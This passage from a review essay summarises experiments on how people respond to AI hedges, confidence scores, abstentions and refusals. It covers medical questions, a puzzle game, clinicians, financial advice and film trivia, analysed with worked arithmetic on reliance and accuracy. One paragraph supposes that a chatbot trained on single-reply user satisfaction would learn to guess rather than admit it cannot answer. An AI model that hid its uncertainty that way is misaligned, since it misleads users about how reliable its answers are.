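Suppose a hedge lowers users' agreement by 10 percentage points on wrong answers and by 5 on right ones. If half of the system's answers are right, users' accuracy rises by 2.5 points (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5). If 90% are right, it falls by 3.5 points (0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5). When half the answers are right, a hedge improves accuracy if it lowers agreement more on wrong answers than on right ones, but when 90% are right, the drop on wrong answers must be more than nine times as large.

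When a question has many possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one. If she finds the right answer with probability $r$, the gain shrinks to $(1-p)\,r\,d_W$ while the loss stays the same. In the first example, the gain and the loss cancel when $r = 0.5$.

In three of the experiments below, the system got at most half of its answers right. Such low accuracy favours any signal that makes people more cautious, but a signal that helped in these experiments could do harm in a product that is usually right.

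### Hedges before medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran a preregistered experiment with 404 crowd workers in the United States. Each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers with links from a fictional search engine. The answers were lightly edited replies that Microsoft's Copilot had given in July 2023. Four were right and four were wrong.

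One group saw the answers without hedges. A second group saw half of the answers begin with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and a third saw half begin with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether an answer was right. The table gives estimates from statistical models that allow for differences between people and between questions.

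| Outcome | No AI answers | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | – | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Wish to use it (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Confidence in its answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Agreement with its answers | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Used their own web search | 92.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
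| Accuracy | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges lowered participants' agreement with the system's answers by 6.1 percentage points (p < 0.05) and raised participants' accuracy by 8.9 points (p < 0.01). The hedges also made participants less confident in the answers and less inclined to use the system, though they considered it just as trustworthy. A company that tracked only how many people wanted to use the system again would judge the hedges a failure despite the gain in accuracy.

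Participants who saw no AI answers still gave the same answer as the system 58.4% of the time, so agreement alone doesn't measure reliance. Only the difference in agreement between groups shows how much the system influenced people.

Impersonal hedges had smaller effects than first-person hedges, and none of those effects was significant in the comparison with unhedged answers. This doesn't establish that impersonal hedges work less well. When Kim and colleagues compared the two hedged groups directly, the groups differed significantly only in their wish to use the system. Within the impersonal group, agreement dropped significantly, from 84.7% for unhedged answers to 70.9% for hedged ones. Within the first-person group, it dropped from 79.5% to 73.4%, which wasn't significant.

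In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge raised participants' accuracy by 8.4 points (from 43.6% to 52.0%) when the system was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points (from 92.2% to 89.2%) when the system was right. By the formula above, such a hedge improves decisions as long as the system is right less than about 74% of the time. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy by 15.2 points when the system was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points when it was right, so they improve decisions only if the system is right less than about 57% of the time.

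Hedges that appear mainly on wrong answers would help users more than these random ones, but they would also have to be common to make much difference. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested gave wrong answers 44% of the time, and they hedged about 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. If those hedges worked like the first-person hedge here, which raised users' accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the answer was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 when it was right, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.7 points (0.44 × 0.247 × 8.4 − 0.56 × 0.111 × 3.0).

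Part of the benefit in the experiment may have come from participants checking every answer more carefully after seeing some hedged ones. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, participants in the first-person group got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge.

Even so, the group without AI answers did best. Nearly all of its members searched the web, while most people who saw an AI answer did not. On the questions the system got wrong, which were half of the total, the group without AI was right 64.7% of the time. Hedges reduced the harm from the system's wrong answers but didn't eliminate it.

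The experiment also shows that checking is hard to measure. In the raw data, participants with AI answers said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources on 64% to 72% of questions, but they had clicked a link on only 31% to 35%. Some may have exaggerated, and others read only the link titles. One participant, for example, took a title that matched the answer as confirmation. Neither kind of hedge made a significant difference to checking between groups, but within the first-person group, participants reported searching the web more often for hedged answers (34.1%) than for unhedged ones (23.0%).

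Kim and colleagues excluded 252 of 656 completed responses under rules they fixed in advance. The participants had no personal stake in the questions. They also used the system only once, so the experiment can't show whether people start to ignore hedges they see every day.

### Scores, highlights and longer explanations

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, adapted this design to compare three numerical displays. Their 192 participants, 48 in each group, answered eight medical questions using replies from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Half of the replies were right. One group saw no uncertainty display, and another saw a single score for the whole reply, drawn as a bar. A third saw a diagram that split the reply into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw words shaded in red, darker where the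 model had given a word a lower probability.

| Display | Agreement overall | Agreement, right replies | Agreement, wrong replies | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

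Shading individual words significantly increased agreement, although a warning should reduce it. Agreement rose by about 6 points on both right and wrong replies, so overall accuracy stayed the same. A more detailed table in the paper puts the first group's agreement with wrong replies at 47.2% instead of 51.7%, which would make the shading look worse. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level cues reassure people. A model assigns high probabilities to most of the words it writes, even in a wrong answer, so a mostly unshaded reply may look as if the system had checked it. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what needed checking, and others called it "visual noise".

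The diagram with a score for each step left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. Participants who saw the scores clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without scores, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Both differences were significant. Participants who saw the scores also said more often that they had based their answers on the AI.

Villavicencio and colleagues treat that effect as a risk, but the diagram group also searched more selectively than the group without scores. It searched on 33.9% of the questions where the reply was wrong and on 15.7% of those where it was right, a significant difference that didn't appear in the group without scores. Its accuracy was only about one point lower. The diagram may have helped people decide when a search was worthwhile, or it may have led them to believe that the system had already checked the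 reply. One participant didn't verify anything because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

The single score made people less sure of their own answers without significantly changing how often they agreed or checked. None of the displays significantly affected accuracy. But with 48 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

These comparisons also vary several things at once. The bar, the diagram and the shading differ in appearance and in the source of their numbers. The model stated the scores for replies and steps, while the shading used token probabilities. The researchers deliberately left the numbers uncalibrated to reflect what current products might display, and some participants noticed that the stated certainty "did not always match the quality of its answers". The results therefore don't show how people would respond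 to accurate scores.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) varied how certain a model's explanations sounded and how long they were. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, although the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Explanations worded to match the model's internal confidence helped people judge which answers to believe. Adding a long justification to a hedged answer may therefore undo some of the hedge's effect.

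### Hedges in the wrong places

Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compares hedges that appear only on errors with hedges that follow a model's own estimate of its uncertainty. The study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person sees a target pattern and describes pieces to an AI worker, which must find them among 24 similar ones. The person can't see the worker's board. If she asks for "the pink spiral piece" and there are two, the worker may place the wrong one and say only that it placed the piece.

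The 210 participants took the role of the person instructing the worker, GPT-4.1. They read a recorded exchange up to one of the worker's replies, rated how likely it was that the worker had chosen the intended piece, and said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The worker had placed the right piece only about 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions of the exchanges, with 41 to 43 people per version.

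In the table, a sound decision means accepting a right placement or not accepting a wrong one. The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates. The first uses the worker's actual accuracy of 36%, and the second uses a hypothetical accuracy of 80%, assuming people would accept moves at the same rates.

| What participants saw | Accepted, right moves | Accepted, wrong moves | Sound decisions | Sound decisions if 80% right |
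|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 43% | 68% |
| Message and precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56% | 71% |
| Same, with hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 67% | 72% |
| Same, with hedges chosen by the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54% | 58% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 68% | 66% |

With the original messages, participants accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description that expressed no doubt cut the acceptance of wrong moves by about 21 points, a significant improvement. A reader who asked for a pink spiral can recognize the mistake without a hedge if the message says the worker placed a blue one.

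Adding hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones cut acceptance of wrong moves by roughly another 21 points (p = 0.049). Participants then did about as well as those who could see the board. Messages with descriptions and messages with hedges were almost equally long, so length can't explain the difference. But a product can't place hedges this way, because doing so requires knowing which moves are wrong.

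The version that a product could use hedged whenever the model's reported beliefs about the pieces were spread out enough. In these exchanges, that spread was no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones. This version hedged on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the moves it hedged on were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves.

Participants noticed these hedges as readily as the perfectly placed ones. They rated the worker's apparent confidence at 57 out of 100, compared with 59 for the perfect hedges and 86 for the descriptions alone. But these hedges also appeared on some right moves and missed some wrong ones. Participants accepted right moves 49% of the time when they were hedged, compared with 87% for the same moves without the hedge. They accepted wrong moves that the model failed to flag 62% of the time, up from 56%. They may have taken the absence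 of a hedge as a sign that the move was safe.

Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good, but the evidence for harm is tentative. Neither the drop from 87% to 49%, which rests on 13 moves, nor the rise from 56% to 62% has a significance test. In the closest test, which covered all right moves, flagged or not, acceptance was 18.4 points lower, but this wasn't significant (p = 0.09). Acceptance of the errors the model flagged fell from 57% to 41%, which wasn't significant either (p = 0.22). However, the gap between acceptance of right and wrong moves was significantly smaller with the model's own hedges (10 points) than with perfect hedges (37 points).

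The experiments also disagree about what an occasional hedge does to the answers without one. In Kim and colleagues' first-person group, people seemed more suspicious of unhedged errors, while Poelitz and colleagues' participants accepted them slightly more often when the model chose the hedges. Neither study tested this effect. (Poelitz and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues as having found no improvement in accuracy from hedging, but the improvement from first-person hedges was significant.)

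Participants in the puzzle study judged recordings, and their choices had no consequences. In a live game, a person who asks for clarification has to wait for it and may tire of asking.

### Why decisions may not improve

Changed behaviour may not lead to better decisions if the signal is poorly targeted, or if people have no better answer than the system's. Poelitz and colleagues describe an example of the second problem from a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy. In their summary, displaying confidence scores made people more likely to accept high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones, as intended, but decisions didn't improve because people also struggled with the cases in which the system had low confidence.

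As with deferral, users who take over the cases the system is unsure about improve the results only if they handle those cases better than the system does. Otherwise, the confidence score changes their behaviour as intended but brings no benefit.

Looking things up can give users that advantage, but only if they can judge what they find. One participant in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment said they had carefully checked the answers by web search and felt very confident, but got only half of the questions right.

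Confidence scores can also fail when people most need them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. For each bonus question, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw suggestions from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before making a final choice. Across 1,440 decisions, people and AI together did better than either alone. But when the players and an AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to pick the right answer worked little better than chance.

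In one example, players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. They correctly said nitrogen. One AI agreed with 87% confidence, and the other proposed carbon with 93%, so following the more confident AI would have led to the wrong answer. Different developers had built the two systems, so 93% from one does not necessarily indicate a higher chance of being right than 87% from the other.

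People may also stick with a mistake when an AI agrees with it. When the players' first answer was wrong and one of the two AIs repeated it, the team passed up a correct suggestion from the other AI in 64.5% of cases. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers more often. The players were experts who enjoyed the game, and the AI systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary users or newer systems.

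Users' experience of an AI's accuracy may influence them more than the confidence it displays. Rechkemmer and Yin found in 2022, again according to Poelitz and colleagues, that stated confidence influenced whether people believed an AI's answers, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them. The trivia players could also silence an AI teammate for the rest of a game, and its recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether they did. Yet 73% of these decisions came later than would have been best, often after wrong answers had lost the team points. Users who have to learn from errors suffer the consequences of those errors, and in many settings they never find out that an answer was wrong.

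In a long answer, a score or a hedge doesn't tell the reader what to check. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews in which 12 daily users of language models marked passages they doubted in biographies and in explanations of historical events and scientific concepts. They marked single dates, whole sentences, entire paragraphs and contradictions between sentences, and sometimes couldn't say whether they were uncertain. Both very specific and vague details made them suspicious. Participants who knew little about a subject tended to doubt the whole text instead of any particular claim.

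Mei and colleagues then built a tool that groups doubtful content into items to inspect, ranks them by priority, explains the concern and suggests how to address it. In a test with 18 people who had limited time to check a text, the tool made checking more efficient and less tiring than ordinary confidence cues did. The test was small and changed several features at once, but its results fit those of the puzzle study, where a precise description helped people more reliably than the model's own hedges did.

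### How often users question answers

Participants in experiments are asked to make a decision about a question, but in everyday use nobody asks people to check anything. Biswas and Lin (2026) examined what users wrote after receiving an answer in real conversations. Their paper, *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, uses one collection of chats that people had shared publicly and another from ChatGPT users who agreed to have their conversations recorded.

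A language model sorted the users' replies. A reply counted as checking if it asked for a source, an explanation or confirmation ("Are you sure?"), and as challenging if it disputed the answer or offered a correction. A reply that did neither and moved on from a checkable claim counted as accepting. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 replies to checkable claims or recommendations.

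That figure leaves out answers that ended a conversation, so it isn't the share of all answers that users question. Nor is it the share they verify, because the records contain no clicks or web searches. Someone who looked up a claim elsewhere and found it correct would count as accepting the answer, while a user who asks "Are you sure?" counts as checking, though she is only asking the same system again. One person reviewed samples of the model's labels and agreed with about nine in ten of those for checking and challenging, but the study didn't measure how many such replies the model missed.

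Uncertain wording in an answer was only weakly associated with what users did next. After adjusting for topic, answer length and model, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher when the answer contained such wording, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. If users normally check 15 answers for every 100 they accept, a 10% increase would bring that to 16.5. In technical help, uncertain wording went with slightly more checking and fewer challenges. The data are observational, so these differences may have other causes, such as models hedging more on questions that users already find doubtful.

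Differences between conversations were much larger. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, users in the tenth with the most questioning checked or challenged at least 71% of the time. These conversations were more common in technical help than in writing tasks, perhaps because users can tell that a fix doesn't work as soon as they try it. The 28.7% average therefore combines many conversations with little visible questioning and a smaller number with a lot.

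Checking also depends on whether an answer gives users a source to check. In these records, 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, while only 1.33% contained a web address. The program that detected these appeals was right about two thirds of the time in a small sample. Correcting for this would reduce the ratio of appeals to web addresses from 24 to 1 to about 16 to 1. The records also understate how many source links users saw, since some platforms' exports dropped them. Among the Perplexity answers that seemed to cite something, 40% had no source left in the released data.

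The experiments on hedges and scores took place in a more favourable setting, because Kim et al. and Villavicencio et al. both supplied links with every AI answer. Neither study varied the links separately from the signals of doubt, so it is unknown how much a hedge's effect depends on having a linked source. Biswas and Lin cite research in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, but also work showing that citations can raise trust even when they give the claim little support.

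## How users respond when the system withholds advice

A user can accept or reject a hedged answer, but when a system abstains, she has to decide without its help and may draw conclusions from its silence. If the coding agent in the double-charge example makes no claim about its repair, the developer may suspect that the repair failed, that the fault is unusually hard to find, or that there was nothing worth reporting. Studies of abstention therefore need to examine both how well people handle the cases the system leaves to them and how they use the advice they still get.

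### Deciding alone

Developers often test abstaining systems by simulation, using decisions that people made without AI and assuming they would decide the same way when the system abstains. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states.

Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can each cause it, alone or together, so every patient required three decisions about treatment. The clinicians judged the first three patients without AI. For the other six, an AI model scored how likely each cause was. For about half of the clinicians, the researchers replaced the wrong scores, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you". Those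 clinicians first had to confirm that the message could appear whether the AI had scored the condition as likely or unlikely. The table covers only the decisions for which the researchers had marked the AI's score to be withheld.

| What clinicians saw | Right decisions | Treated without the condition | Untreated with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's score | 50% | 55% | 41% |
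| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores removed the unnecessary treatments that wrong scores had caused. But clinicians missed about as many needed treatments when the system deferred as when it wrongly rated a condition such as pneumonia as unlikely. They may have taken the missing score to mean that the condition was absent, or paid more attention to the conditions that still had a score.

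The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to these changes, and the researchers found a problem with case selection after they had collected the data. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with these tools may make clinicians less likely to misread the absence of advice, but the two groups also differed in age and profession, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between them was significant.

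An earlier experiment was more encouraging. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used wildlife conservation data and found that people became significantly more accurate when they learned that the system had deferred but didn't see its prediction. Jabbour and colleagues think it matters that this system showed either its whole output for a case or none of it, whereas their own clinicians often saw a missing score beside scores for the other conditions.

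The deferral rule described earlier depends on $q$, the chance that the recipient is right. If a hospital estimates $q$ from decisions clinicians made without AI, it could set its threshold wrongly, because telling clinicians that the system has deferred can change how they decide.

### Accepting advice after a silence

Withholding some advice can also affect whether people follow the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this with a preregistered experiment on personal finance. They recruited 600 people online and analysed data from the 455 who passed their checks for bots, attention and comprehension.

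Each participant made eight decisions, such as how to invest $20,000 of retirement savings for 30 years. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were sound. Participants chose an option, read the AI's message and could then change their answer. They never found out whether they had been right.

The AI advised 213 participants on all eight decisions. The other 242 saw "No advice available" on two tasks chosen at random from the third to sixth. On two of those four tasks, the always-advised group instead got a recommendation for a sound option other than the one they had picked. On the last two tasks, the AI recommended a sound option that the participant had not chosen, regardless of group, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

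The study's "experts" are the 115 participants who rated their own financial skill highest. In the table, "final answer" means the answer a participant gave after the AI's message.

| Outcome | Experts, always advised | Experts, some advice withheld | Others, always advised | Others, some advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice, tasks 7–8 | 38.2% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental effort of using the AI (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.14 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
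| First answer sound, tasks 7–8 | 65% | 71% | 61% | 60% |
| Final answer sound, tasks 7–8 | 78% | 87% | 90% | 85% |
| Final answer sound, tasks 3–6 | 85% | 82% | 93% | 84% |

With abstention, acceptance rose by 15.1 percentage points among self-rated experts and fell by 5.3 points among everyone else. The difference between the two effects was significant (p = 0.016), but the fall on its own was not. Over the whole sample, acceptance was 64% with or without abstention, so a company that looked only at the average would conclude that withholding advice made no difference.

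The result depends partly on who counts as an expert. The difference between experts and others was larger under stricter definitions, and smaller and not significant under two looser ones. When the researchers measured skill by the accuracy of people's early answers instead of their self-ratings, they found no such difference.

Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that advice tires confident people because they repeatedly have to weigh it against their own judgement. Withholding advice occasionally gives them a rest, but leaves people who feel unsure with a hard question and no help. Effort ratings fell only among experts, which fits this account, as does experts' behaviour over the session. When their first answer was wrong, experts who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while acceptance rose from 61% to 67% among experts who experienced abstention.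 Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance more than it increased it, although the decline wasn't quite significant (p = 0.08).

In the statistical analysis, the reduction in mental effort raised experts' acceptance by only 2.3 points, so effort explains less of the difference between experts and others than the paper's abstract implies. Participants also rated their effort after the last task, so those who had rejected the advice may have remembered the tasks as more tiring. Annoyance is another possible cause, because the AI disagreed with always-advised participants about three times in the first six tasks, compared with once in the other group. Among the 55 always-advised experts, the number of disagreements didn't predict later acceptance, but a sample that small could easily miss an effect.

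An exploratory analysis that adjusted for first answers found that abstention also affected final accuracy differently for experts and non-experts (p = 0.036). Experts who had experienced abstention finished nine points ahead of experts who always received advice, but they were already six points ahead before they saw the advice, so advice can account for only part of the gap.

Because the advice was always sound, accepting it could never make an answer worse. With a system that is sometimes wrong, the same increase in acceptance could cause experts to make more errors. The random silences also withheld only good advice, which directly reduced the share of sound answers. On tasks 3 to 6, 84% of non-experts' final answers were sound when some advice was missing, compared with 93% when it was always there. A real system would try to withhold bad advice, a benefit Wolczynski and colleagues deliberately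 excluded to isolate people's reaction to the silence.

The abstention group was also told that any advice it received was "high-confidence, high-value input", which withholding advice at random can't ensure. People might react worse to a system that withholds advice without such a favorable explanation.

### How people take a refusal

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that users trust a system's answers more if it sometimes admits ignorance, which is one hope for abstention. The 599 participants each read 18 questions with replies the researchers had prepared using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some saw nine true and nine false answers. Others saw two or four refusals, with the remaining replies split equally between true and false. Half of the participants who saw refusals also got a reason, such as "as I found conflicting information."

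Participants rated false answers as less accurate than true ones. But they rated answers from a system that sometimes refused to answer as no more accurate than answers from one that always answered. Wolczynski and colleagues likewise found no significant increase in people's confidence in the AI's advice.

People liked refusals least. On a scale from 1 to 5, satisfaction with an unexplained refusal averaged about 1.2. Explaining the refusal raised the average to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but the increase to 1.4 when there were four wasn't significant. Based on the published averages, false answers scored about 3.0, so participants were more satisfied with a wrong answer than with an explained refusal, even though they could partly tell that the answer was wrong.

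Participants were slightly more satisfied on average with the system that never refused (3.38) than with the one that gave two explained refusals (3.21), although half of the first system's answers were false. The refusals in this experiment replaced true and false answers equally, and participants had no stake in the questions. Someone who has acted on a false answer about their medication might value a refusal more. Even so, a developer who trains a chatbot on users' satisfaction with single replies would probably teach it to guess.

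Participants with a strong need for closure, meaning that they dislike uncertainty and want definite answers, gave lower overall ratings to systems that withheld advice. They were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones.

Most other research concerns safety refusals, where the system declines a request because the answer might do harm. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues in which users found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave information or pointed them elsewhere. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five responses, from a flat refusal to full compliance. People preferred partial compliance to a flat refusal. In partial compliance, the system gives general information without actionable detail and never states that it is refusing.

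That approach doesn't work as well when the system refuses because it doesn't know the answer. A vague reply may please the user, but she won't learn that the system couldn't answer her question.

A refusal can also affect users after the conversation ends. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports a survey of 53 users and mental health professionals, followed by 16 interviews, about refusals in conversations where people sought emotional support. Respondents judged the long-term psychological effects more favourably than the short-term ones. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced such a refusal, so much of this evidence is opinion about what refusals might do.

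### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Handing a case to a person works best if they recognize when they don't know the answer either, so that they can look it up or pass the case on. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, access to AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" responses (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*).

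Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that Step 3.5 Flash, the model supplying the advice, nearly always got wrong. In Study 1a, participants could query the model live. The model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later studies used prerecorded answers. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically. Some participants in Studies 2 to 4 gained $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one, while declining cost nothing.

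| Study | Money at stake | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

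In Study 3, participants without money at stake answered 68% of the questions without AI (coverage) and got 59% of those answers wrong (selective risk). With AI, they answered 98% and got 89% of those wrong. They gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so they must also have abandoned some right answers for the AI's wrong ones. In Study 2, the average confidence of participants without stakes rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI.

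Financial incentives helped a little. Participants asked for advice less often and gave more right answers, and in Studies 3 and 4 those with AI also declined to answer more often. But they still answered far too often. Under these payoffs, participants should have answered only when they were more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 3, participants with AI lost an average of 6 cents per question, compared with half a cent without AI, and would have lost nothing by declining every time.

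Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants got no feedback and couldn't have known that. Newer models often answered the same questions correctly when the researchers tried them, so someone used to good chatbots had some reason to trust the advice. Participants received unreliable advice without warning, so the experiments don't show whether people would stop saying "I don't know" as readily with a system that is usually right. In that case, answering more often might be reasonable.

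Related experiments by Shaw and Nave suggest that people detect some of a chatbot's errors but still follow most of its wrong advice. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, participants who consulted a chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

These results are a problem for any system that shows users an uncertain answer and relies on them to question it. A clinic could reduce the risk by having staff answer before they see the system's answer, as in the spinal-scan study, and by letting them choose "I don't know". Withholding the system's answer also lets users remain unsure, but only until they ask another chatbot the same question.

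The AI in these experiments was designed never to abstain, so we don't know whether an AI that admits ignorance makes people more willing to admit their own. The clinicians' missed treatments are a reason not to assume that people whose AI withholds an answer will behave like people who never had an AI. A direct test would have the AI decline to answer some of the film questions and measure how often participants then declined too.
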